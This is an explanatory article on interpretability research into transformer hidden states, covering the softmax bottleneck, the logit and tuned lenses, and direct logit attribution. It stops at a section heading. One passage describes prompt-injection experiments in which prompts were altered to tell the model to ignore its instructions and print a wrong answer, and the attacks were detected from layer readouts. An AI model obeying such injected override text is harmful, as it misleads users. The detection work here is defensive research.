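# How transformer hidden states represent candidate next tokens during text generation

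## How a transformer turns a hidden state into a choice of next token

A transformer language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position in the text, each layer produces a vector called a hidden state. The final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the probability of every token in the model's vocabulary. The software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Candidate tokens are those with a noticeable share of the probability, such as "mat" and "floor" after "The cat sat on the".

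A fixed formula turns the final layer's hidden state into a probability for each candidate next token, so how that state represents the candidates is known exactly. No such formula covers the earlier layers. Some researchers think each layer holds a running guess at the next token. Others find that the middle layers represent concepts, as well as words that come later in the sentence. Still others suspect that the methods used to read hidden states partly produce these findings.

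### From text to the last hidden state

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and gives each one its number in the vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a made-up example in which "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532, 2224. The model uses each number to look up the token's row in its embedding matrix, a table with one row of d numbers per token. That row is the token's vector, and at this stage it is the same wherever the token occurs. The simplest designs then add a second vector that encodes the token's position, while many others build position into a later step.

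This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running sum at one token position to which every layer adds its output. The value of the sum after a layer is the hidden state. Each layer makes two additions, one from an attention block and one from a feed-forward block:

a = h + attention(norm(h), norm of the earlier positions)

new h = a + feedforward(norm(a))

Attention brings information from earlier positions into the current one. The model uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, while a mask blocks later positions. It scales the results, turns them into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. Several of these attention heads run in parallel, and the original 2017 transformer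 used eight. The feed-forward block is a two-layer network that works on one position at a time, so only attention can move information between positions.

The smallest version of GPT-3 has 12 of these layers and the largest has 96. Some later models have more. Each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it, so the last hidden state equals the state after any earlier layer plus everything the later layers added. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives this identity in full. A later layer can still cancel an earlier layer's contribution by adding its negative. The logit lens, a method for reading an earlier layer's state as a list of scored tokens, treats the later layers' contributions in this identity as zero.

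The residual stream is fairly well understood at the start and end of the network, but researchers disagree about what happens in between. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the stream at first holds little beyond the identity of the token at that position, and at the final layer a single matrix multiplication turns it into the next-token prediction.

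### From the last hidden state to a token

After the last layer the model normalizes the vector once more. In the textbook version it subtracts the mean of the d numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and offset. Then it multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each row yields one dot product, and that number is the token's logit, its raw score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. In a single line:

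p = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The probabilities in this formula depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Many models reuse the embedding matrix, transposed, as the unembedding matrix, so the same d numbers that represent "mat" in the input are used to score it as a possible next token.

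The model's output probabilities are then used to choose the next token. Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest probability, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin note that people rate text from methods that favor the most probable tokens as more accurate and coherent, but also as more boring and repetitive. None of these methods changes the hidden state that produced the probabilities, so two sampling runs can choose different tokens from identical hidden states.

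The loop is the same when the model runs on encrypted text. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) deals with servers that run a model without ever seeing an unencrypted token. The server still turns the final hidden state into logits, selects the largest, appends that token's embedding to the context and repeats the process.

### An invented example with four tokens

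Suppose a toy model has hidden states of three numbers and a vocabulary of four tokens. The values are invented, and the example ignores normalization. The text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the last hidden state is (2, 1, 0). The logit of "mat" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0 = 2.5, and the other three logits are calculated the same way. The last two columns show the effect of changing the hidden state to (2.5, 1, 1).

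| Token | Row of W_U | Logit | Probability | Logit after the move | Probability after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 0.5, 0) | 2.5 | 0.54 | 3 | 0.51 |
| floor | (0.5, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.33 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| roof | (0.5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.12 | 2.25 | 0.24 |
| idea | (-0.5, 0, 0.5) | -1 | 0.02 | -0.75 | 0.01 |

The model ranks the four tokens by multiplying the vector (2, 1, 0) by their token rows. The vector itself contains no entry for "mat" and no ranked list with "mat" first. It determines the ranking in much the same way that a spot on a map determines the distance to every town, even though the map doesn't list those distances.

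Nobody can therefore edit one candidate without affecting the rest. The obvious way to promote "roof", shown in the table, is to add its row, (0.5, 0, 1), to the hidden state. This raises the logit of "roof" by 1.25 and doubles its probability. But the logit of "mat" rises too, by 0.5, and those of "floor" and "idea" rise by 0.25 each. The probability of "idea" falls even though its logit rises, so a researcher who tracks logits through the layers and one who tracks probabilities could describe the same event in opposite terms.

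The row for "idea" equals half the row for "floor" plus half the row for "roof" minus the row for "mat". The same equation holds for the logits whatever the hidden state is, so any three logits determine the fourth.

### Far fewer numbers than tokens

In the toy model, this tie doesn't limit which probabilities the model can produce. Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so three numbers are enough to produce any set of four positive probabilities. They would not be enough for five tokens, and real models have far more tokens than numbers in each hidden state. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 768 numbers in each hidden state and 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, or about 65 tokens for every number.

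*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gave the resulting limit its name. The logarithms of the true next-token probabilities form a table with one row for every context and one column for every token. The model has to reproduce this table, up to a constant added to each row, as the product of two matrices, the hidden states with d numbers per context and the token rows with d numbers per token. Such a product has rank at most d, so d of its rows are enough to build all the others by scaling and adding. If the rank of the true table exceeds d + 1, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one context. A bigger network with the same d does not remove the limit, because the limit comes from the final multiplication.

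Yang and colleagues hypothesize that real language has a rank this high, but nobody has the true table to check. They suspect that small changes of context shift the continuations in too many ways for a few hundred dimensions to cover. For example, "North" often leads to "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history. They also built a model that averages several softmax distributions, which frees it from the rank limit. On the Penn Treebank, a standard test corpus, it reduced perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) from 58.8 to about 56 with slightly fewer parameters. These were recurrent networks, an older design, but the output step is the same. The gain supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to, because later work found that the rank argument could not fully explain it.

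*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) mentions that criticism and gives a more concrete version of the problem. In its example, a jester has to decide whether to bow first to the woman or to the king, and the text breaks off just before the choice, so the sensible candidates are "woman" and "king". In GPT-2's output matrix, however, the rows for "woman", "king", "queen" and "man" tend to form a parallelogram, with woman + king roughly equal to queen + man. Because each logit is the dot product of the hidden state with a word's row, the logits of "woman" and "king" add up to about the same total as those of "queen" and "man", whatever the hidden state. "Woman" and "king" therefore cannot both score well above the other two. In the paper's illustration, GPT-2 gives "king" a probability of 0.70, "queen" 0.15 and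 "woman" only 0.05.

Lengthening the hidden state does not help if the parallelogram is exact. In practice it is only approximate, so both wanted words can score slightly higher than the unwanted ones. Chang and McCallum give an example in which the two embedding sums differ by a vector of length at most 0.01 and the hidden state has a length of at most 20. The two logit totals can then differ by at most 0.2. The logit of the weaker wanted word can therefore exceed that of the stronger unwanted word by at most 0.1, making it at most about 10 percent more probable.

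But the bottleneck barely restricts the probability of the single most likely token. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that hidden states of two numbers can give the top token its correct probability to any precision, for any vocabulary size. Suppose the token rows are evenly spaced around a circle and the hidden state points at one of them. That token gets the highest score, and lengthening the hidden state raises its probability smoothly from an equal share towards 1. The other tokens' probabilities then depend on their positions on the circle and can't be set separately. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even a randomly filled output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens.

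These results are probably compatible with the jester example, because random rows almost never form small parallelograms, whereas training pushes the rows of related words into them. Basri and Jacobs also report supporting tests on trained matrices, which suggests that cases like "woman" and "king" are isolated exceptions. Still, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice, so opinion has not settled.

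Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow hidden state does its damage during training. The error signal for tens of thousands of logits has to pass back through it, and in five model families, including GPT-2 and Llama 3, they found that the signal lost 95 to 99 percent of its magnitude on the way. They also trained a model with 576-dimensional hidden states on a toy language in which every text is one symbol repeated. The model learned the language when the vocabulary was small, but as they increased the vocabulary towards 131,072 symbols, it eventually failed at every learning rate they tried, even though weights that solve the task exist.

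A token can rank high among the candidates read off a hidden state even when nothing in the text suggests it. In the jester example, "queen" can rank high because its row in the output embedding matrix lies near the midpoint of the rows for "woman" and "king".

### What one step passes to the next

Suppose the draw in the toy example falls on "floor". The software looks up the embedding of "floor", puts it at the next position and runs the layers again. In standard generation, the model discards the distribution and receives only the sampled token as new input (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*). That input doesn't include the fact that "mat" was more probable than "floor", at 0.54 to 0.33, or that there was a draw at all. If a user had typed "The cat sat on the floor", the model would have computed the same hidden states, apart from rounding.

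Earlier positions remain available to the model. At every layer, it computes keys and values for each position, which *InfoFlow KV* (2026) defines as linear projections of the hidden states there. Serving software stores them in a key-value cache. When a new token arrives, the model computes a key and a value for that token only and attends to the stored ones for the earlier text. *Beyond Speedup* (2026) describes this procedure layer by layer. The cache saves computation without changing the result. The mask keeps later text from altering earlier positions, so recomputing everything would give the same vectors.

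So when the model processes "floor", it can still attend to the second "the" in the sentence, where it computed the states that led to the candidates "mat", "floor" and "roof". Choosing a token doesn't change those states. Only the last layer's output is unavailable to later positions, because attention in the last layer uses the output of the layer before it. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) makes the same distinction in its notation, with the cache as the memory that carries over and the final-layer state as a summary of the current step. The vector (2, 1, 0), which determined the probabilities exactly, is therefore not used again once the software has chosen a token.

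The architecture allows later positions to pick up information about the losing candidates, but doesn't guarantee that they do. Zhuang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on this. They fed back a blend of the sampled token and the distribution it came from, without further training, and four models improved on mathematics, programming and graduate-level questions. This suggests that the models do not fully recover the lost distribution through attention, although better benchmark scores alone do not show what caused the improvement. Earlier states can also hold information about words well beyond the next one, which later positions can attend to.

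### Reading a state and changing it

Researchers study hidden states by reading them and by changing them. Reading a state means extracting information from it without affecting the model's run. The result may be a readout, which is a list of tokens or scores like the one the logit lens produces. It may also be the output of a probe, a small separate model trained to predict some property from the vector, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. In an intervention, researchers change the vector partway through a run, let the remaining layers continue from there, and check whether the output differs.

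A probe's success shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it. The toy example's hidden state could have a fourth number, equal to 1 if the text mentions an animal and 0 otherwise, with a zero in the fourth place of every token row. A probe would then detect mentions of animals without error, but setting that number to 0 or 100 would leave every logit unchanged.

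In a middle layer, the token rows can't show whether the model uses the fourth number, because dozens of attention heads and feed-forward blocks still come between the state and the output. The probe's accuracy is the same whether some of them respond to that number or none do. Token readouts have this weakness too. If the logit lens ranks "mat" first halfway up the stack, the state there, once normalized, has a large dot product with the row for "mat". But the model performs that multiplication only at the end, and the layers in between may be responding to something else in the vector.

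Curth and colleagues used both approaches on the same task. They gave models short family stories, such as one in which Michael has a son John and John has a sister Elizabeth, ending on a sentence that needs the word "daughter". They used the logit lens to track how the answer became readable from layer to layer, and an intervention called patching to find where the information behind the answer was located. For patching, they changed one family relation in a story so that the model's answer changed, and ran both versions. They then copied the hidden state at one layer and one position from the original run into the altered run and let the remaining layers finish.

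The measure is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, rescaled so that 0 means the patch had no effect and 1 means it fully restored the original answer. If patching the altered word still works at a deep layer, either the word's meaning has not yet moved to other positions or the last position gets it directly from there. If patching the last position works well before the final layer, all the relevant information about the word has already reached that position. The logit lens cannot distinguish these cases because it shows only what can be decoded at the position where it is applied.

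This kind of patch replaces a whole hidden state, so it cannot show which part of the vector caused the effect. The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations* change only part of the state. They use the Jacobian lens, which assigns each vocabulary token a direction in the residual stream, based on the average effect that a small change to the stream has on what the model outputs now or later. The experimenters measure how strongly a state points along two of these directions, swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. If the output then changes to match the swap, the two directions had an effect on it, which a list of top-ranked tokens could not show.

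## The view that each layer holds a running guess at the next token

Iterative inference is the view that an intermediate hidden state already holds a provisional prediction of the next token, and that each later layer adjusts this prediction until it becomes the output. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) describe each layer as incrementally updating a latent prediction. They call the series of predictions, one per layer, the prediction trajectory, and they found that it tends to converge smoothly on the model's output.

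The term "iterative inference" comes from work on image classifiers. *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) studied residual networks, which add each layer's output to a running sum, as transformers do. Its claim was narrower than the one now made for language models. In two of the four networks it tested, the first few layers changed the representation drastically, and only the higher layers made small corrections. Removing one of those first layers ruined the classifier's accuracy, while removing a single higher layer usually made little difference. The higher layers mainly helped with borderline images, where a small shift in probability could change the label.

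*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) applies the idea to models for tabular data. As further support, it cites self-repair, in which later layers partly correct the errors of earlier ones. It also treats iterative inference as compatible with the discovery of specialized neurons and circuits, so the view does not require every layer to do the same kind of work.

### The logit lens

If a middle state holds a prediction, the simplest way to look at it is to treat the state as though it were the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. The researcher runs the model as usual, copies the hidden state h after some layer and puts it into the formula meant for the last one:

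logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The model's actual output is

output = softmax(W_U norm(h + everything the later layers add))

The lens leaves out the later additions, and how much that matters depends on what they are.

In the toy example, the last hidden state was (2, 1, 0) and the model gave "mat" the highest probability. Suppose the state one layer earlier was (1, 2, 0), and the last layer added (1, -1, 0).

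| Token | Logit from (1, 2, 0) | Probability | Change from the last layer | Final logit | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.34 | +0.5 | 2.5 | 0.54 |
| floor | 2.5 | 0.56 | -0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| roof | 0.5 | 0.08 | +0.5 | 1 | 0.12 |
| idea | -0.5 | 0.03 | -0.5 | -1 | 0.02 |

The same numbers fit three explanations, and the logit lens gives "floor" at 0.56 in all of them. Under iterative inference, the model's guess was "floor", and the last layer changed it to "mat", perhaps using something from earlier in the text. Alternatively, the last layer might add (1, -1, 0) to every state, in which case "floor" ranked first only because the logit lens left out that constant. Or the last layer might swap the first two numbers of every state, which for (1, 2, 0) also means adding (1, -1, 0). The earlier state would then have held "mat" all along, encoded differently.

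### What the 2020 post found

The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each hidden state. nostalgebraist ran it on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the top token at every second layer. The lowest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Higher layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses, though some passages skipped a stage. After "GPT-3, an", the intermediate guesses included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", one intermediate guess was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", before the later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". The later layers do not always improve the guess. After "model with 175", where the paper has "billion", the lens showed "million" and the model's final top guess was a comma.

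nostalgebraist also tracked the model's eventual first choice back through the layers. In most cases the middle layers had already narrowed the field drastically, even if they had the leading candidates in the wrong order. This is the main evidence in the post for guesses that form well before the last layer.

One example, however, counts against the running-guess view, on which one would expect a prediction to build up over many layers. nostalgebraist gave the model two sentences that both contain the phrase "when people say plasma", and cut the second off before "plasma". The model correctly predicted the word, but "plasma" ranked poorly until the very last layers, even though simply continuing the repetition would have produced it and the first "plasma" remained unusually readable at its own position.

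nostalgebraist first concluded that the model discards the input token almost immediately and works in "predictive space" from then on. Readers suggested further measurements, and these softened the claim: the input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands, out of 50,257. The post rests on a few passages and gives no averages over a large sample. Its author also warned that hidden states probably contain other information that a list of tokens can't show.

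### Where the logit lens failed

The method worked less well on other models. Belrose and colleagues found that with BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT, the top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readouts made no sense before layer 21, even with a fix by nostalgebraist that keeps the model's last layer as part of the lens.

They also found a systematic bias. Averaged over many texts, the logit lens gave some tokens far more probability than the model's output did, and others far less. This undermines the idea of a guess that changes in response to evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction known in advance. If the lens always gives "the" too little probability at layer 10, we can predict without looking at the text that this probability will rise in later layers.

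To measure the bias they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far a distribution q departs from a reference distribution p:

KL(p, q) = sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q)

The divergence of q from p is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and grows as q gives too little probability to tokens that p favors. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. In the toy example, the divergence of the earlier readout from the output is about 0.17 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averaged logit lens distribution differed from the averaged output by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Belrose and colleagues also compared models from the Pythia family, and the averaged outputs of the smallest (160 million parameters) and the largest (12 billion) differed by only 0.0068 bits.

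### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy was to correct the state before reading it. For each layer they train a matrix A and a vector b, and then apply the logit lens to the result:

tuned lens = softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

A map that multiplies by a matrix and then adds a constant vector is called affine. The vector b can correct for the first mundane explanation in the toy example. If the last layer always adds (1, -1, 0), training can set b to (1, -1, 0), and the lens will assign 0.54 to "mat" one layer early. The matrix A can correct for the second, since it can swap the first two numbers. Neither can supply information that attention has not yet brought in from other positions. If the change to "mat" depends on such information, training can at best fit the lens to what usually happens.

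Training adjusts A and b to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final output and the lens's output, averaged over ordinary text. The model's weights, including the unembedding matrix, stay fixed. Because the target is the model's own distribution rather than the true next token, predicting text better than the model does would not reduce the loss. Each map starts as the identity, so the lens initially matches the logit lens, and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Training a full set of maps takes under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

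The tuned lens was tested on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. On all of them, it predicted text with much lower perplexity and far less bias than the logit lens. Its results also varied less between separately trained Pythia models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced sensible tokens in layers where the logit lens had produced none.

Like a probe, a trained lens might pick up information that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed the same directions while the model ran. At layer 18 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, directions with larger effects on the lens's output also tended to have larger effects on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would be a perfect match). They found no direction that strongly affected the lens's output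 but had little effect on the model's. In a second experiment, on the 160-million-parameter Pythia, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways. The similarity was greater in later layers, and somewhat greater for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

They also looked for links between the trajectory and properties measured without any lens, including the difficulty of a question. They defined a question's prediction depth as the layer after which the top answer stops changing, and compared it with how late in training the model had settled on its answer. With the tuned lens, questions that the model learned late also tended to settle in later layers on all 11 tasks they report, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The tuned lens gave a higher correlation than the logit lens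 on eight tasks, and the logit lens correlation was negative on two.

Another test used prompts containing worked examples with wrong answers. Earlier research with the logit lens had shown that such examples often harm the predictions read from early layers less than the final predictions. The tuned lens gave the same result for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work. Predictions from the final layer fell to chance, while those from an earlier layer were still better than chance. This is hard to explain if the intermediate readouts are only blurred copies of the output.

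The detection of prompt injections gives this view only limited support. Belrose and colleagues inserted a command to ignore the instructions and print a wrong answer, then tried to identify the attacked prompts from their trajectories, using detectors trained only on normal prompts. On five of nine tasks, the better detector's score for separating the two groups was perfect to two decimal places. When the trajectories came from the logit lens instead, the same detector was close to useless on some of those five. But a standard method applied to the raw hidden state of a single middle layer did as well on all five, and better on two others. The attack clearly changes the middle of the network, but detecting that change doesn't require assuming that the layers hold a series of guesses.

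### Trained lenses after 2023

The tuned lens is still in use. *What do your logits know?* (2026) uses the 2023 method and training settings on models that answer questions about images. The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of when open models can explain closed ones, replaced its logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 test prompts and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though it trained only one set of lenses.

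The choice of lens greatly affects readings of the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four models reading Wikipedia. After the first layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the ten most common tokens in English made up more than 75 percent of the top readings, compared with about a third of the model's final choices. Later layers changed about 80 percent of those early readings. Gupta and colleagues call this "guess-then-refine", meaning that the model starts from common words when it has little context. The logit lens instead shows mostly rare tokens in the early layers, which they attribute to its failure to decode those layers.

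Cutting the weight of "the" in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000 still left it as the second most frequent early reading, so the pattern is less likely to be a simple artifact of that training. But this does not establish that these words are the model's guesses. A lens that minimizes average divergence will fall back on word frequencies whenever a state holds little else about the next token, whether or not the model is guessing.

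Gupta and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment is more convincing because it checks the lens against behavior. According to the lens, the four answer letters reach the top ranks in the first half of the network, and the later layers choose among them. To test this, they copied the hidden state from a sentiment question, which has the answer "positive" or "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the switch happened at about the layer the lens predicted. In Llama 3 8B it did not, partly because the lens ranked "neutral" among the top options for the sentiment task.

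Cost kept trained lenses on fairly small models until August 2026, when Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, applied them to Llama 3.3 70B. Its hidden states have 8,192 numbers each, so a single matrix A contains 67 million. They replace it with

A = I + B C

where I is the identity, B has 64 columns and C has 64 rows. This reduces each lens to about one million numbers, a saving of 98.4 percent. The corrections can change the state along at most 64 directions, apart from the constant b.

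Pettyjohn and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for the training target. The full KL divergence compares probabilities for all 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, for every lens and every position. One shortcut keeps only the few hundred tokens to which the model gives the highest probability, rescales both distributions over that set and compares them. It saves the most memory, but it ignores any probability the lens wrongly gives to other tokens, and it works poorly in early layers. The other computes the terms for the top tokens exactly and estimates the rest from a random sample. They prove that the average of this estimate equals the full divergence, and they used it for most of their experiments.

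With these savings, they trained 482 lenses on the 70-billion-parameter model, six in each of its 80 layers and two more at the ends. The six lenses in each layer read the residual stream at several points and the inputs and outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which showed that the software works at that size but not whether the lens would be useful. Earlier work had trained lenses on models of up to 20 billion parameters, and a separate project in 2026 reached 32 billion.

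The small lenses closely match the full ones near the output, but less so in earlier layers. In GPT-2 small, both kinds gave the same top token 89 percent of the time at the last layer but only 57 percent at the first. Pettyjohn and colleagues could not make this comparison for the 70B model because they could not train full lenses for it on their hardware.

Their results weaken some of the 2023 case for the tuned lens. On GPT-2 and two Llama models, the logit lens detected prompt injections almost perfectly on the same five tasks, so they conclude that the large gap in the original paper is probably specific to Pythia. At 70B parameters, the tuned lens did better only on harder knowledge questions. On one science test it scored 0.80 and the logit lens scored 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

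Prediction depth depends partly on how the lens was trained, and so does any statement such as "the model has made its choice by layer 20". In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, full lenses trained on the complete divergence settled on the final answer four to five layers earlier, on average, than small lenses trained with the shortcuts.

A readout can also be a poor guide to where to intervene. Pettyjohn and colleagues ranked the component types in Llama 3 8B in two ways: by how many toxic words their lenses showed, and by how much toxicity fell when they subtracted a "toxic" direction there. The two rankings were negatively correlated (-0.43). Feed-forward outputs showed the fewest toxic words, but subtracting the direction there reduced toxicity the most.

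### The case for a shared coordinate system

These methods all work only if the middle layers use roughly the same coordinates as the last layer, or coordinates that a simple map can convert to them. The architecture does not guarantee this. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate the vector at every layer and still compute the same function, and the logit lens would then show gibberish.

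The strongest argument for iterative inference is that ordinary training discourages layers from rotating the stream's coordinates. Each layer adds to the stream, so the existing coordinates stay in place by default, while rotating them requires a large and exact addition. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the model's weights, which is smaller for many small changes than for one big one. For example, a single change of size 4 adds 16 to the penalty, while four changes of size 1 add 4 in total. nostalgebraist expects a model trained this way to move from input to output gradually.

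Jastrzębski and colleagues give a mathematical version. Let L(h) be the loss, or prediction error, from reading a state h directly with the output formula. If the later additions are small, then

final loss ≈ L(h) + sum over later layers of (addition · gradient of L)

The gradient points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Training lowers the left-hand side, and it can do so by making each addition point against the gradient. Such an addition also improves the prediction one would read from the state at that point. The derivation assumes only that layers add to a running sum, so it applies to transformers too.

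Belrose and colleagues checked this in Pythia 6.9B. At every layer, the addition pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time. The cosine between the two, which would be -1 if they were exactly opposed, never exceeded 0.05 in size, but even 0.0006 is unusual among random vectors of the same dimension. The alignment is therefore real but slight. A cosine of 0.05 puts only 0.25 percent of the addition's squared length along the gradient, and the measurement doesn't show what the rest does. The formula also constrains only the sum across layers, so a layer can make the readable guess worse without raising the training loss if a later layer makes up for it.

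Other evidence suggests that the coordinates change slowly with depth. When Belrose and colleagues removed any single layer of Pythia 6.9B except the first, perplexity barely rose. In Pythia 12B, a lens trained on one layer usually worked on neighboring layers with a modest loss of accuracy. But the statistics of the hidden states differed more between layers that were further apart, often with a sharp change at the last layer, so the tuned lens needs a separate map for each layer. Pettyjohn and colleagues' results are consistent with this gradual change, since in GPT-2 small a correction along 64 of 768 directions came close to the full lens in the upper layers.

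Repeating layers is a more direct test, because a layer that refines a guess should be able to refine it again. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran a block of layers several times in trained models without retraining them, and report that the states became more stable and their meaning continued to sharpen. In image classifiers, however, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that sharing the same weights across layers during training made the representations grow uncontrollably unless special measures were taken.

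If iterative inference is correct, the tokens that a good lens finds in the middle layers should be candidates for the next position, and their probabilities should gradually approach those in the final output. Researchers who think the middle layers hold concepts reject the first prediction. They expect to find ideas and later words there, many of which would not fit as the next token, and they look for them with tools such as the Jacobian lens. Researchers who distrust the lenses question the second prediction. A tuned lens is trained to reproduce the final output, so it can "skip ahead" to an answer that the model has not yet computed. This training would also tend to produce a smooth trajectory from any hidden states that carry progressively more of the necessary information.

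## How layers raise and lower the scores of candidate tokens

If each layer revises a guess at the next token, its revisions must change the tokens' scores, or logits. Researchers can trace those changes to particular parts of the network with a method called direct logit attribution. This works because the last hidden state is a sum of those parts' outputs, and the model multiplies that sum by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

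### Splitting a logit into contributions

Without normalization, the derivation takes two lines. Let e be the embedding at the start of the residual stream, c1 to cn the vectors that the attention and feed-forward blocks add to it, and w the candidate token's row in the unembedding matrix. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the separate dot products:

h = e + c1 + c2 + ... + cn

logit = w · e + w · c1 + w · c2 + ... + w · cn

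Each term is one block's direct contribution to that token's score. An attention block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and a feed-forward block's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so each block's term can be split further into one term per head or neuron.

In the toy example, the state before the last layer was (1, 2, 0) and the last layer added (1, -1, 0). Suppose attention contributed (1, 0, 0.5) of this and a single neuron contributed (0, -1, -0.5).

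| Token | Logit before the last layer | From attention | From the neuron | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | +1 | -0.5 | 2.5 |
| floor | 2.5 | +0.5 | -1 | 2 |
| roof | 0.5 | +1 | -0.5 | 1 |
| idea | -0.5 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -1 |

The neuron lowers the logit of "mat" but still helps "mat" overtake "floor", because it lowers the logit of "floor" by twice as much and only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. "Mat" goes from 0.5 behind "floor" to 0.5 ahead, and attention and the neuron each contribute half of that change. For this reason, researchers often measure each component's contribution to the difference between two logits instead of to a single logit.

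Normalization complicates the derivation at one step. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain are both linear, so they can go into an adjusted row w', and the learned offset adds a constant for each token. But the model also divides by s, the standard deviation of the numbers in h, and s depends on all the contributions together:

logit = (w' · e + w' · c1 + ... + w' · cn) / s + constant

With s fixed at its value in the actual run, the terms still add up exactly. But each term only approximates the effect of removing its component, since removing it would also change s. Some neurons, called "entropy neurons", act mainly through s. They add a long vector whose dot product with every token's row is near zero, which makes s larger and shrinks all the logits together. If s doubled in the toy example, the probability of "mat" would fall from 0.54 to 0.41, but direct logit attribution would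 give the neuron responsible a contribution of about zero.

A second limit is that the method measures only a component's direct effect on the scores. A head in an early layer might copy information about the cat to the last position, where twenty later layers use it to arrive at "mat". The head's vector may have a dot product of zero with the row for "mat", so its term is zero, even though "mat" would not get the top score without the head. The method works best for components near the output, because few layers remain to transform what they add.

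### What a neuron adds

A feed-forward block contains thousands of neurons. Each has input weights, which determine how strongly it responds to the current state, and an output vector v, which training fixes. On a given token the neuron adds

activation × v

to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to a token's logit is activation × (w' · v) / s. Apart from s, only the activation depends on the text. A researcher can compute w' · v for the whole vocabulary without running the model and get a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes and demotes.

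Mor Geva and colleagues introduced this way of reading feed-forward layers in 2021, when they described the layers as key-value memories. In their account, the input weights are keys that respond to patterns in the text, and the output vectors are values that make particular next tokens more likely. In 2022 they argued that the layers build predictions by promoting concepts, or groups of related tokens, in the vocabulary space.

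Many current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights. One set opens or closes a gate, the other sets the size and sign of the activation, and the neuron multiplies the two results. When the gate is open, a positive activation adds v to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the same neuron can promote or demote a token depending on the sign. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies these neurons by comparing the directions they read with the directions they write. Many are "input manipulators", which change the same direction they respond to. Such a neuron could strengthen a candidate that is already present, or cancel it.

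### Do neurons have one meaning each?

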